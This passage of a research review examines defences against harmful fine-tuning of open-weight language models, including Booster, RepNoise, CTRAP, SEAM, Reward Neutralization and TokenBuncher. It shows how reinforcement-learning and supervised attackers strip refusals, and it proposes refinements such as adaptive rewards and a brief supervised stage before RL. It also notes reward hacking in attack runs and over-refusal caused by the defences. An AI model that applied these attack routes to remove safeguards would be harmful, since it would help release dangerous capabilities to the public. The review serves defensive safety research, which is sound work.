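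Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, make the same assumption about the attacker. Their method combines two earlier defences, Vaccine and Booster. Vaccine disturbs the model's internal activations during training on refusals, to help the refusals survive later shifts. Booster computes the gradient g on harmful examples, takes one small step in the direction an attacker would go, and computes the gradient g̃ there. It then adds λ(g − g̃) to the safety gradient, which steers the model away from weights where a harmful step makes fast progress. They tested the combination on ten prompts with one run per setting, and the highest refusal rate after an attack, 50%, came from Booster alone. They treat the pattern in their results as tentative.

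In both methods, the simulated attack is one training step on harmful answers that the defender already has, whereas an RL attacker supplies no answers.

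## Reinforcement-learning attacks on defences built for supervised fine-tuning

Feng and colleagues tested whether a reinforcement-learning (RL) attacker can get past defences built for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They cite preliminary experiments by Rosati and others in which RL had already done so. In their own study, they first compared SFT and RL attackers on models with only ordinary refusal training, then ran RL attacks on models protected by four published defences.

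### Two attackers on undefended models

The comparison used three open-weight models: Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct. Both attackers took harmful questions from the same public collection, but the RL attacker used GRPO with a learned judge instead of the collection's answers. The two attacks used similar amounts of computation. Every run took less than an hour on the same two processors, although RL took a third longer than SFT on the smallest model. The SFT attacker had nearly four times as many questions. Feng and colleagues estimate that the alternative, instruction-tuning a model without safeguards, costs roughly 270 to 1,400 times as much as either attack.

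The result of SFT depends heavily on the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, so they ran it at three rates. In the table below, the harmful score is the percentage of answers that a classifier marked unsafe, across 313 StrongREJECT requests. (Hossain and colleagues used StrongREJECT's own grading scale, so their figures are not comparable.) General ability is the average of the scores on GSM8K, MATH (a harder mathematics test), and MMLU-Pro.

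| Model | Attack | Harmful score | General ability | WMDP-evil accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | None | 9.3 | 63.8 | 16.5 |
| | SFT, low rate | 32.9 | 59.7 | 42.0 |
| | SFT, middle rate | 65.2 | 40.1 | 42.3 |
| | SFT, high rate | 64.5 | 39.5 | 36.2 |
| | RL | 72.5 | 62.2 | 50.0 |
| Qwen 7B | None | 5.8 | 72.3 | 15.0 |
| | SFT, low rate | 30.0 | 71.8 | 30.4 |
| | SFT, middle rate | 65.5 | 47.9 | 52.1 |
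| | SFT, high rate | 68.1 | 49.3 | 11.8 |
| | RL | 78.6 | 72.9 | 65.3 |
| Ministral 8B | None | 20.1 | 55.9 | 14.6 |
| | SFT, low rate | 69.0 | 54.0 | 29.8 |
| | SFT, middle rate | 64.9 | 49.2 | 24.2 |
| | SFT, high rate | 70.9 | 35.6 | 25.2 |
| | RL | 83.7 | 56.3 | 50.1 |

RL produced the highest harmful score on every model and left general ability within two points of its original score. On the two Qwen models, SFT could not match both results at once. The SFT rates that raised the harmful score to about 65% also reduced the model's general ability by around a third.

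The trade-off was milder on Ministral. At the low rate, SFT reached a harmful score of 69% and general ability fell by only two points. On Qwen 7B, SFT at the low rate hardly affected general ability but reached a harmful score of only 30%. More training at that rate might have raised the score, but the experiment didn't test this because the attackers had matched budgets.

Feng and colleagues saw some reward hacking in the RL runs, so they used other models to score the results. One of them, Llama-3.1-70B, rated how useful each answer would be to the person asking, on a scale from 0 to 10. For Qwen 3B on StrongREJECT, the average was 9.4 after RL and between 3.8 and 7.6 after SFT. The gap therefore doesn't depend on a single classifier, which is reassuring because the classifier behind the harmful score was released with the same collection that supplied the training questions.

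The RL attack also worked on a model with 14 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, where the harmful score rose from 1.0% to 78.9%.

### What WMDP-evil measures

The last column of the table shows results on WMDP-evil, a benchmark that Feng and colleagues built. The original WMDP questions test specialist knowledge in neutral language, and a safety-trained model will usually answer them. WMDP-evil tests the same facts in an openly malicious context. For example, a question about the most secure encryption for an office network becomes a question from someone breaking into an embassy's network. A language model rewrote each question in two stages, first adding the malicious purpose and then making it more explicit. The team then kept only the questions that OpenAI's moderation service flagged as harmful.

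The questions are still multiple-choice with four options, so a model needs both the knowledge and the willingness to answer. The untampered models scored about 15%, below the 25% expected from guessing, presumably because a refusal counts as a wrong answer.

After RL, the scores rose to between 50% and 65%. Feng and colleagues describe this as a gain in harmful capability, but the attack most likely released knowledge that the models already had, because it rewarded harmful answers rather than correct ones and the training questions came from a different source. Comparing these scores with each model's score on the original neutral questions would show how much of that knowledge the attack released. Without that comparison, the result is better evidence that RL can remove refusals than that it can build a new ability.

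### How much the supplied answers matter

An SFT attacker trains the model to imitate the answers in a dataset. If those answers are short, careless or wrong, the model learns these faults as it learns to comply. Some of RL's advantage over SFT may therefore come from poor answers in the SFT dataset.

Two odd results point this way. At the middle rate, SFT cut Qwen 7B's score on GSM8K from 89.4% to 33.2%, but its score on MATH only from 70.4% to 61.0%. MATH is harder than GSM8K, which consists of school problems, so a model that had lost its mathematical ability should have dropped sharply on MATH too. A change in how the model answers, such as giving a result without working it out, would better explain the scores. At the high rate, the same model complied with most harmful requests but scored 11.8% on WMDP-evil. A model that answered every question by picking an option at random would score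 about 25%, so this one probably often failed to give a usable choice.

A fairer comparison would train the SFT attacker on answers written by the RL-attacked model. Shenfeld and colleagues used this kind of control on harmless tasks, and SFT then caused no more forgetting than RL. Without it, the experiment can't separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the data. The RL attacker, unlike the SFT attacker, also had a small penalty for drifting from the original model, which may have protected some ability.

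On Qwen 7B, the gap between the RL and SFT attacks was much smaller when both used LoRA than with full training. With LoRA, RL scored 55.0% on WMDP-evil and the better SFT run scored 50.9%. RL still preserved far more general ability, scoring 87.8% on GSM8K against 49.6% for that SFT run.

The cause of RL's advantage matters more to a defender who simulates SFT than to an attacker, who can simply choose RL. If the simulation uses poor answers, the defender prepares for an attack that damages the model it is meant to unlock. An attacker who used better answers, or RL, would not cause that damage.

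### Four defences and how they work

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) sorts fifteen defences by what they are designed to deny the attacker, who needs a model that is both harmful and capable. The defences it calls anchoring, such as RepNoise and Booster, are designed to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. Self-destruction defences, such as CTRAP and SEAM, let the model learn that behaviour but are designed to ruin its general ability in the process.

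**RepNoise**, short for representation noising, comes from Rosati and others. It targets the model's internal activations when it reads harmful text. If these activations look like random noise, later training should have little useful structure to build on. In simplified form, the defender minimises

L_align(θ) − β · L_h(θ) + α · R_noise(θ)

L_align keeps the model safe and useful. L_h is the model's next-token loss on harmful answers, and it has a minus sign because the defender raises it. R_noise measures how far the activations on harmful text are from samples of Gaussian noise. RepNoise simulates no attack, so its protection depends on the attacker being unable to rebuild what the noise replaced. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) warned in *Booster* that harmful fine-tuning can still reshape these activations under some conditions.

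**Booster** is the defence that Akram and colleagues combined with Vaccine. Its developers had noticed that each training step on harmful data lowers the model's loss on other harmful data too, while steps on harmless data do not. They therefore train the model so that a harmful step achieves less. The objective is

L_safe(θ) + λ · [ L_h(θ) − L_h(θ′) ], where θ′ = θ − α · ∇L_h(θ) / ‖∇L_h(θ)‖

L_safe is the loss on refusals to harmful prompts. θ′ is the model's weights after one simulated harmful step, and the bracketed term is the attacker's progress from that step, measured as the drop in harmful loss. If the harmful loss fell from 2.0 to 1.7, the progress would be 0.3, and with λ at 5 this would add 1.5 to the defender's loss.

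Each update works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of L_safe on a batch of harmful prompts paired with refusals.
2. Compute the gradient g of L_h on a batch of harmful prompts paired with harmful answers.
3. Divide g by its length, so that the step has a fixed size α, and take that step to reach θ′.
4. Compute the harmful gradient again at θ′, on the same batch. Call it g̃.
5. Return to the original weights and update them with ∇L_safe + λ(g − g̃).

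Like TAR, Huang and colleagues' Booster treats the simulated shift as a constant, so it doesn't need to compute second derivatives of the loss. Each update then takes three passes through the model.

For a small step, the bracket in the objective is approximately α · ‖∇L_h(θ)‖, so Booster mainly reduces the size of the harmful gradient near the released weights, and only for the kind of harmful answers in the defender's dataset. An RL attacker's gradient comes from the model's own rollouts, weighted by their advantages. This gradient may be large even when the gradient on the dataset answers is small, and both may grow once the weights have moved.

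**CTRAP**, short for collapse trap, also simulates one harmful step, but it trains the model so that at θ′ it answers ordinary dialogue with a fixed, meaningless token. *CTRAP* (2025) reports that, in tests with supervised fine-tuning, its measure of collapse rose sharply on purely harmful data, rose more slowly on mixed data, and stayed low on harmless data. The trap is thus supposed to spare users who fine-tune on harmless data.

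**SEAM** does not need to simulate a full step. *Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025) describes its aim as coupling the training of harmful and harmless tasks, so that progress on one damages the other. The defender trains the two gradients to point in opposing directions. Suppose g_h is the gradient of the harmful loss and g_b the gradient of the harmless loss. A harmful step of size η changes the harmless loss by about

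−η · (g_b · g_h)

If the gradients of the harmful and harmless losses oppose each other, their dot product is negative, and a training step that lowers the harmful loss raises the harmless loss. With a dot product of −1 and a step size of 0.1, the harmless loss rises by about 0.1. SEAM also trains the model to refuse harmful requests and directly raises the harmful loss.

The same formula shows how RL could avoid the trap. If the attacker's update follows an RL gradient r, the harmless loss changes by about −η · (g_b · r). SEAM's training controls g_b · g_h, where g_h comes from supplied answers, but doesn't directly control g_b · r. *Self-Destructive Language Model* leaves to future work attacks that pursue a harmful task while preserving the model's ability.

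### Results under reinforcement learning

Feng and colleagues attacked all four defences with four RL algorithms: PPO, GRPO, RLOO and REINFORCE++. RLOO compares each rollout with the average of the others for the same prompt, while REINFORCE++ takes one rollout per prompt and compares it with rollouts for other prompts. The table gives StrongREJECT harmful scores for Qwen 3B, in percent. The last column averages all twelve combinations of model and algorithm.

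| Defence | Before attack | PPO | GRPO | RLOO | REINFORCE++ | Average, three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3 | 75.1 | 75.5 | 68.4 | 79.2 | 77.9 |
| RepNoise | 1.6 | 69.0 | 76.7 | 66.8 | 84.4 | 74.7 |
| CTRAP | 0.0 | 73.5 | 73.5 | 60.1 | 81.8 | 72.9 |
| Booster | 0.0 | 65.8 | 61.0 | 64.2 | 70.9 | 65.9 |
| SEAM | 0.6 | 72.2 | 77.0 | 56.9 | 73.8 | 71.2 |

The figure for GRPO on the undefended model is 75.5% here, but the paper's comparison of SFT and RL lists 72.5% for what appears to be the same attack. This 3-point gap is larger than the differences under GRPO between the undefended model and the models defended with RepNoise, CTRAP or SEAM. The tables also don't report variation across repeated runs, so small differences mean little.

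Every defence except SEAM on Qwen 7B made the released model safer before the attack, but Feng and colleagues tracked the rollouts during training and found that this protection disappeared within 50 steps. Their own defence, TokenBuncher, kept the StrongREJECT harmful score below 2% in the same twelve attacks.

A low harmful score at release is weak evidence that RL has nothing to reinforce. RL could start against CTRAP and Booster even though neither model gave a harmful answer to any of the 313 StrongREJECT requests before the attack. On HarmBench, each gave one harmful answer to 400 requests. At that rate, an attacker who sampled 10,000 rollouts would expect about 25 harmful ones. The learned judge can also give unequal rewards to a group of refusals. REINFORCE++ doesn't need different rewards for the same prompt, and it produced the highest StrongREJECT score on all three undefended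 models.

The harmful score isn't enough to judge CTRAP and SEAM, because a compliant but useless model would count as a success for the defence. The defended models' general-ability figures were measured before the attack, so they can't show whether the traps worked. The usefulness ratings from the judge, Llama-3.1-70B, are some evidence. After GRPO, it rated the CTRAP model's answers at 6.9 on Qwen 3B, against 9.5 for the undefended model. The gap was similar on Qwen 7B, but on Ministral the CTRAP model scored slightly higher than the undefended one. The judge gives incoherent answers a zero, so a partial collapse could explain the lower ratings on Qwen. If there was a collapse, it didn't make the models useless, as their WMDP-evil scores also show.

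### Booster's partial protection

Booster did better than the other three defences, especially on WMDP-evil. The next table shows Qwen 3B's accuracy on that benchmark before and after GRPO, and two measures of general ability before the attack.

| Defence | WMDP-evil, before | WMDP-evil, after | GSM8K, before | MMLU-Pro, before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5 | 50.0 | 81.0 | 44.9 |
| RepNoise | 13.0 | 41.1 | 60.8 | 32.4 |
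| CTRAP | 10.5 | 38.1 | 59.6 | 19.5 |
| Booster | 4.0 | 22.7 | 57.6 | 30.4 |
| SEAM | 8.6 | 37.7 | 66.4 | 37.3 |

With Booster, accuracy after the attack was less than half that of the undefended model and slightly below chance. Booster also reduced post-attack accuracy on the larger models, from 65.4% to 38.5% on Qwen 7B and from 50.2% to 34.4% on Ministral. Its largest effect on the StrongREJECT harmful score was on Qwen 7B under REINFORCE++, where it lowered the score from 79.9% to 49.5%. Training against a simulated supervised step can therefore give some protection against RL.

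Some of Booster's protection may come from damage to the model. Booster lowered Qwen 3B's MMLU-Pro score by about a third before any attack. On Ministral, it cut MMLU-Pro by 46% and WMDP-evil accuracy after the attack by 31%, so the loss of general knowledge could account for the whole effect. This loss explains less of the effect on Qwen 3B, because CTRAP lowered that model's MMLU-Pro score more than Booster did and still left WMDP-evil accuracy at 38.1%.

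The defences also made models refuse more harmless requests. On XSTest, a benchmark for excessive refusal, the undefended Qwen 3B answered 91% of the safe prompts. Booster reduced this to 76% and RepNoise to 49%. Ministral defended with SEAM answered only 18%.

Given these side effects, the defences may not have been working as intended. Feng and colleagues used each method's default settings, which its developers had chosen for other models. The clearest sign of a problem is SEAM on Qwen 7B, which reduced GSM8K accuracy from 89.4% to 36.4%, yet had a harmful score of 6.1% before the attack, no better than the undefended model's 5.8%. Better settings might have made the defence stronger, or at least less damaging. Tuning experiments by Hossain and colleagues give some reason for doubt, since their improved settings helped against a mild supervised attack but hardly at all against a strong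 one.

### Whether the attack had to be reinforcement learning

Feng and colleagues attacked the defended models only with RL, so the defences could have failed because of RL itself or because the attack was stronger than the developers had planned for. Showing that RL specifically defeats these defences would require an equally strong SFT attack on the same models.

Other studies have since shown that SFT can be enough to break these defences. Zloczower and colleagues applied six defences, including Booster and CTRAP, to four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They then attacked each defended model with ordinary SFT at three learning rates, but trained for longer. All 72 runs made the model more harmful. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the highest rate, the six defended models finished with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.528 for the undefended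 model.

CTRAP's trap was also weak in that study. On Zephyr-7B, a chat model, harmfulness rose from 0.03 to 0.52 while average accuracy on four general tests fell only from 57% to 50%. Attacks other than RL can therefore also make a CTRAP-defended model harmful while leaving it fairly capable. But some defended models lost much more ability, and one defence, VAA, kept harmfulness low on Zephyr throughout.

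Another part of the explanation may be that the RL attacks on the defended models changed all the weights, whereas many of these defences were built with LoRA attacks in mind. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), which introduced PATCHER, tested Booster against full-parameter SFT on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. Booster gave no advantage over ordinary refusal training. After the attack, the model with Booster complied with 57.4% of the requests in AdvBench, a set of harmful prompts, compared with 56.0% for ordinary refusal training.

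On the present evidence, RL gives the attacker a better result. It removed refusals from the undefended models with little loss of ability and without supplied answers. The four defences didn't stop RL from removing refusals, but only a matched SFT attack could show whether they are weaker against RL than against SFT.

### The missing test of TAR

Feng and colleagues did not test TAR, whose protection depends on much longer simulated attacks than Booster's. Booster's partial success is some reason to think TAR's protection might also carry over to RL, since both methods train the model to resist simulated harmful fine-tuning. Tamirisa and colleagues found that longer simulated attacks gave better protection against SFT. But most of these RL experiments measure whether the model still refuses harmful requests, and TAR did little to preserve refusals even under the supervised attacks it simulated.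 A fair test would also need the hazardous-knowledge version of TAR and an RL attacker who rewards correct answers on that subject.

Hossain and colleagues later tested TAR, but not against an attack that used a reward. The main experiments in the PATCHER paper tested it against supervised fine-tuning and jailbreak prompts. The RL results for Booster and CTRAP cover defences that look one step ahead, on models of at most 8 billion parameters, against an attacker with a single reward model. They do not show whether a defence that simulates dozens or hundreds of supervised steps would withstand RL for longer.

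## Reward Neutralization: refusals that give the attacker nothing to reward

RepNoise, Booster, CTRAP and SEAM prepare a model for an attacker who supplies harmful answers, but an RL attacker doesn't need to supply any. *Fight Fire with Fire* (Cao, 2025) instead targets the differences in reward between rollouts, which an RL attacker does need. Its method, Reward Neutralization, trains a model to answer harmful requests with very short refusals that contain almost no information. If every rollout is such a refusal, they should all earn about the same low reward, and the attacker's update should shrink to almost nothing.

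Ordinary refusals give the attacker more to reward, because some are slightly more informative than others and RL can reinforce those. This happened in one of Cao's attacks on an undefended model. The model first responded to a request for help breaking into a wireless network with a polite refusal. After ten steps it still refused but added some tips, and the attacker's reward model scored the answer 2 out of 10. After 20 steps the model complied, and its answer scored 9.

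### Training the short refusals

The defender also uses GRPO, but with a reward that is highest for refusals containing the least information. Elaboration, such as explanations or technical details, lowers the reward even when the model refuses. Cao trained on 60 to 80 prompts for each type of harm and treated each type separately. The defensive reward levelled off after about 60 to 80 steps.

This takes little compute, because the defender never simulates an attack and so has no inner loop. Cao trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four graphics processors with 24 GB of memory each, far less than TAR needed for a model of similar size.

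Cao argues that a small set of prompts is enough because RL changes the model's behaviour across a whole subject, whereas supervised fine-tuning only ties particular answers to particular inputs. The experiments don't test this explanation. A natural comparison would be a model trained to give one fixed short refusal through supervised fine-tuning, but Cao didn't train one.

### Results over 200 attack steps

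Cao attacked defended and undefended versions of three models with 200 steps of GRPO. The tests used 20 prompts on biochemical hazards and 20 on cybercrime, none of which appeared in the defence's training data. A reward model scored the answers from 0 to 10 for harmfulness and technical detail, so the harmful scores below are not percentages.

| Model | Before attack | Step 20 | Step 50 | Step 100 | Step 200 |
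|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, undefended | 0.0 | 1.0 | 8.9 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, defended | 0.0 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, undefended | 0.0 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 4.8 | 7.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, defended | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Ministral 8B, undefended | 0.3 | 5.8 | 8.4 | 8.9 | 7.3 |
| Ministral 8B, defended | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

No defended model scored above 2.0. Cao reports that the undefended models went from 0–2 to 7–9 within 50 steps, which is true of Llama and Ministral but not of Qwen, which had reached only 2.5 by then and took much longer to pass 7. Feng and colleagues also found that fewer than 100 RL steps could get past most models' built-in safety training, so the rapid collapse is not specific to Cao's setup.

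Ministral is the clearest success, with a score of zero throughout. The other two defended models' scores drifted upwards. Defended Qwen reached 2.0 after 200 steps, a level that undefended Qwen passed between steps 20 and 50. The attack stopped too early to tell whether defended Qwen was starting a slower version of the same collapse or would have stayed near 2.

An average of 2.0 is also hard to interpret because Cao doesn't report how the scores were distributed. Every answer might contain a little harmful detail, or two answers in nine might score 9 while the rest score 0. The second case would be much worse for the defender. With 20 prompts per domain, a single answer that jumped from 0 to 9 would raise that domain's average by 0.45.

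The same kind of reward model supplied the attacker's reward and measured the harm. This is a reasonable test of the defended models, since a low score means the attack failed at its own objective. But it may exaggerate the harm from the undefended models, because RL can train a model to score well without producing anything useful. In one example Cao prints, an undefended model after 185 steps responds to a request for a dangerous gas by repeating phrases about unstable chemicals, without giving coherent instructions.

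The defended model's answer to the same request was "As a responsible Bulletin Premiere Saved." This is harmless, but it isn't a refusal. If the attacker's updates had vanished, the model should still have given the short refusals it had learned. The attack evidently changed the weights, but in a direction that didn't help the attacker.

Cao did not measure how the defence affects general ability or responses to harmless requests. This is a serious gap, because a model that has learned to give curt refusals about biochemical hazards might also give them to a chemistry student. Booster and SEAM both made models refuse more harmless prompts in Feng and colleagues' tests. Cao also did not test any other defence for comparison.

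### Why learning slows when rewards barely vary

Cao calls the results a "constructive proof" that such a defence is possible, but the paper contains no theorem. The closest result comes from Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*. They proved that, for a prompt x,

‖∇_θ V(x; θ)‖ ≤ 6 · L · γ · σ^(2/3)

V is the model's average reward on the prompt, and the left side is the size of the gradient of V. L is the length of the answer in tokens, and γ measures how strongly the model's raw next-token scores respond to a change in the weights. σ is the standard deviation of the reward across the model's answers. If σ falls by a factor of 1,000 and the other terms stay the same, the upper limit on the gradient falls by a factor of 100.

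The bound doesn't depend on the average reward, so a model that always earns a poor reward gets as little signal as one that always earns a good one. A much better answer hardly affects the expected gradient if the model almost never gives it. SFT doesn't have this problem, because an improbable target answer produces a large loss and usually a large gradient.

Razin and colleagues looked for the effect in seven text-generation datasets, using the older models GPT-2 and T5-base. Three had many prompts on which rewards were low and barely varied. In one of these three, the story question-answering dataset NarrativeQA, the correlation between a prompt's reward variation and how much training changed its reward was 0.48 for RL and 0.05 for SFT.

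Poor exploration could have caused the same pattern, so they also ran small classification tasks in which a program can score every possible answer and compute the exact gradient. They first trained each model to spread its probability over several labels per example, then rewarded only one label. For a tenth of the examples, the rewarded label was one the model had not learned to give. Even with exact gradients, RL failed to learn these examples in a reasonable time, while SFT learned them quickly. A model that only ever refuses is in a similar position when an attacker rewards compliance.

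In a simplified linear model, they proved that the time RL needs to get such an example right grows at least as fast as 1/σ², while for SFT it grows no faster than ln(1/σ). At σ = 0.01, 1/σ² is 10,000 and ln(1/σ) is about 4.6.

There is good theoretical support for Cao's basic idea, but the theory predicts slow learning, which stops entirely only if the reward variance is zero. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower limit on the time training needs to raise the average reward by a fixed amount. The limit grows as the reward variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises the limit tenfold. Real training may take far longer than this minimum. Defended Qwen's slow drift fits a defence that delays the attacker.

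The 2023 theorem covers plain reward maximisation and, at the start of each iteration, PPO. It doesn't directly cover GRPO, which Cao's attacker used. GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group, so with a large group the expected gradient is roughly ∇V / σ. Dividing the bound by σ as well gives

6 · L · γ · σ^(−1/3)

This grows as σ shrinks, because GRPO magnifies small gaps in reward, so the bound no longer forces the update to be small. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* reports that its conclusions held in experiments with GRPO, so low variance still seems to slow GRPO in practice.

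The optimiser may matter too. Adam, the usual choice, rescales gradients. Razin and colleagues argue that this doesn't help the attacker, because Adam rescales the whole batch together and the prompts with little variation remain negligible beside the others. Cao's attacks, however, appear to have used only prompts from the defended domains, so there may have been no stronger gradients to outweigh the weak ones. Adam could then have amplified the remaining noise, which might explain how the defended model ended up writing nonsense.

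### The claim about any reward

Cao claims that the defended model's expected reward is roughly constant and low for every harmful prompt in a trained domain and every reward function the attacker might choose. This claim is much stronger than the experiments can support.

The defence needs the model's likely answers to earn nearly equal rewards from the attacker, and a low average reward doesn't guarantee this. Suppose one rollout in a hundred scores 10 and the rest score 0. The average is only 0.1, but the standard deviation is about 1, and RL will reinforce the rare harmful answer whenever it appears.

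It can't meet that condition for every reward unless the model gives practically the same answer every time. Any two different answers will get different scores under some reward, even if both are refusals. For example, a reward based on length scores a five-word refusal differently from an eight-word one. Some variety in wording is hard to avoid, and Cao doesn't report how much the defended models' refusals varied.

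Such a difference wouldn't necessarily help the attacker. Rewarding longer refusals may produce only longer refusals, and the attacker would still need a way to get from those to harmful content. Short refusals may well make that way harder to find. But Cao tested only rewards for detailed harmful answers, so the claim about other rewards rests on argument. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that the same reward model can give one language model almost no signal and another a strong one. Whether rewards are flat therefore depends on both the model and the reward, and the attacker chooses the reward after seeing the model.

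Cao's attacker did not adapt to the defence. Zloczower and colleagues found this weakness across the field, where researchers mostly evaluate defences against fixed attacks that are not tailored to them.

Cao extends the claim to other families of algorithms, including value-based methods, which learn to predict the reward of each choice, and preference methods such as DPO. Razin and colleagues note that value-based methods do not suffer from the vanishing-gradient effect they describe. These methods would still have little to learn from if every answer earned the same reward, so Cao may be right about them in practice. DPO is a clearer exception because its standard form trains on pairs of answers collected in advance, so the attacker can supply a harmful answer that the defended model would never produce.

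### How little supervised training restores the signal

In a result that is encouraging for defenders, Razin and colleagues found that obvious adjustments to RL, such as higher learning rates, more random sampling and an entropy bonus, didn't raise the training reward on NarrativeQA above that of ordinary RL. They had expected this, because a language model has so many possible outputs that extra randomness is unlikely to lead to better ones.

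A first stage of SFT, however, made a large difference. The table shows the average training reward on the three datasets where the problem was worst, each with its own reward scale.

| Dataset | Before training | RL only | SFT only | SFT, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA | 0.110 | 0.101 | 0.493 | 0.537 |
| ToTTo (describing tables) | 0.024 | 0.095 | 0.305 | 0.342 |
| CommonGen (writing sentences from given words) | 0.130 | 0.164 | 0.224 | 0.265 |

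Most of the improvement on NarrativeQA came from SFT itself, so these figures alone don't show that SFT made RL work. A more informative experiment by Razin and colleagues cut the supervised stage to 1% of the labelled examples and 40% of the training steps. This model was noticeably worse than the fully supervised one, but RL then closed almost all of the gap, reaching 96% of the reward that followed full SFT. The short supervised stage had also greatly reduced the number of prompts on which rewards barely varied.

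The same sequence could plausibly get around Reward Neutralization. Fine-tuning on a few supplied answers could make some of the model's rollouts comply, and RL would again have differences to reinforce. Someone would have to write or find those answers, which makes the attack less convenient than RL alone, but it might need far fewer of them than SFT alone. No part of Cao's method is designed to resist this first stage, and adversarial fine-tuning undoes ordinary refusal training within dozens of steps.

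The minimum number of examples an attacker would need is uncertain. Razin and colleagues worked with small models on harmless tasks, where the models often failed because they continued the input text instead of answering. A model trained to refuse may be easier or harder to shift. Cao did not test supervised training before RL. Feng and colleagues tested it against their own defence, TokenBuncher, but neither they nor Hossain and colleagues tested Reward Neutralization.

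## TokenBuncher: lowering the entropy that exploration needs

Cao's method rewards one kind of refusal, whereas Feng and colleagues' defence, TokenBuncher, rewards predictability. It trains the model until repeated rollouts for a harmful prompt are nearly identical, so an RL attacker has few differences between them to learn from.

### From low entropy to a small gradient

The method rests on a theorem that limits how strongly RL can push a predictable model:

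‖∇_θ J(θ)‖ ≤ C · √H̄

J is the attacker's average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the original model. H̄ is the entropy of the model's answers, averaged over the attacker's prompts, and C is a constant. Cutting the entropy by a factor of 100 lowers the upper limit on the gradient by a factor of 10.

The proof treats each complete answer as one choice from a list. The model gives every choice a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities π(y). The argument then has four steps:

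1. To make answer y more likely, training raises its logit and lowers all the others. The gradient of log π(y) with respect to the logits is e_y − π, where e_y is 1 for answer y and 0 for every other answer.
2. The gradient of J is the average of A(y) · (e_y − π) over the model's answers, where A(y) is the reward minus the drift penalty. If A(y) never exceeds A_max in size, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the length of this average to A_max · √(1 − Σ π(y)²).
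3. Σ π(y)² is at least e^(−H), so 1 − Σ π(y)² is at most 1 − e^(−H), which never exceeds H.
4. If a change in the weights moves the logits by at most a factor L, the gradient with respect to the weights is at most L · A_max · √H. Averaging over prompts gives the theorem, with C = L · A_max.

The quantity 1 − Σ π(y)² is the probability that two independent rollouts for the same prompt differ. Suppose a model refuses with probability 0.99 and complies with probability 0.01, and the attacker gives compliance a reward of 1 and refusal a reward of 0. Two rollouts then differ about 2% of the time. The gradient with respect to the logits has length 0.014, compared with 0.354 for a model that complies half the time. The theorem's upper bound for the first model is 0.24, so the true gradient can be much smaller than the bound.

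### What the bound leaves open

The theorem covers plain reward maximisation, not GRPO. GRPO's rescaling of rewards undid Razin and colleagues' limit, but it only weakens this one. In any group whose rewards are not all equal, the squared GRPO advantages average exactly 1, however small the differences in reward. Leaving aside clipping and the drift penalty, the same proof then works with 1 in place of A_max, and the limit becomes L · √H. In the example above, with large groups, GRPO's gradient is about 0.14 for the predictable model and 0.71 for the one that complies half the time. Predictability therefore cuts the gradient by a factor of 5, compared with 25 under plain reward maximisation.

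Adam is a bigger problem for the theory, and Feng and colleagues' attackers used a variant of it, AdamW. Adam bases each weight's step on its recent average gradient divided by that gradient's recent typical size. If every gradient becomes 1,000 times smaller, the step hardly changes. A small gradient therefore slows the attacker only if its useful part also shrinks relative to the noise, and the theorem doesn't address noise. The attacks did change the defended models. After one attack, a model began its answer to a harmful request with "I'm sorry, but I Canulfill That".

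The limit also depends on answer length, because the proof uses the entropy of complete answers, while TokenBuncher's training lowers the average entropy per token. An average of 0.01 per token adds up to 0.2 over a 20-token refusal and to 3 over a 300-token answer, where the limit no longer restricts much. The defended models' refusals are only a sentence or two long, which helps keep their total entropy low.

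Finally, H̄ is an average over the attacker's prompts. The defender doesn't have those prompts, so it can only lower entropy on other harmful prompts and hope the effect carries over.

### Why minimising entropy directly failed

Feng and colleagues first tried minimising entropy directly. They sampled the model's answers to harmful prompts, calculated the average entropy per token, and used it as the loss. Before any attack, the resulting Qwen models gave no harmful answers on HarmBench or StrongREJECT.

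The protection did not last. After attacks with the four RL algorithms, Qwen 3B's StrongREJECT harmful score averaged 67% with the defence and 75% without it. Under REINFORCE++, the score was higher with the defence (85%) than without it (79%). The defence helped Qwen 7B more, lowering the average from 75% to 53%, but the model still complied with most requests after two of the four attacks.

The rewards from the first ten attack steps suggest why. A noticeable share of the rollouts already scored as harmful, so RL had harmful responses to reinforce. The attacker's prompts were similar but not identical to the defender's, and the model still sometimes complied with unfamiliar prompts.

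### Entropy as a reward

TokenBuncher uses the same measurement as a reward instead of a loss:

R(q, y) = −H̄(y)

where q is a harmful prompt, y is one of the model's answers, and H̄(y) is the average entropy over the answer's tokens. The defender samples several answers per prompt and trains with GRPO. If four answers have entropies of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, the first three each get an advantage of about 0.58 and the last gets −1.73. The update shifts probability away from the erratic answer and towards the predictable ones.

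The entropy reward generalises far better than direct minimisation. After a GRPO attack, Qwen 7B's StrongREJECT harmful score was 2.2% with the entropy reward alone and 42.5% with direct minimisation. Feng and colleagues credit RL's exploration, which reaches unusual answers that direct minimisation misses. But direct minimisation also used sampled answers, so sampling can't be the whole explanation. Another difference may contribute, though no experiment tests this. Direct minimisation makes the model more confident in every answer it samples, whereas the reward favours the more predictable answers over the rest. An occasional answer that drifts towards compliance is probably less predictable than a stock refusal, so the reward would discourage it.

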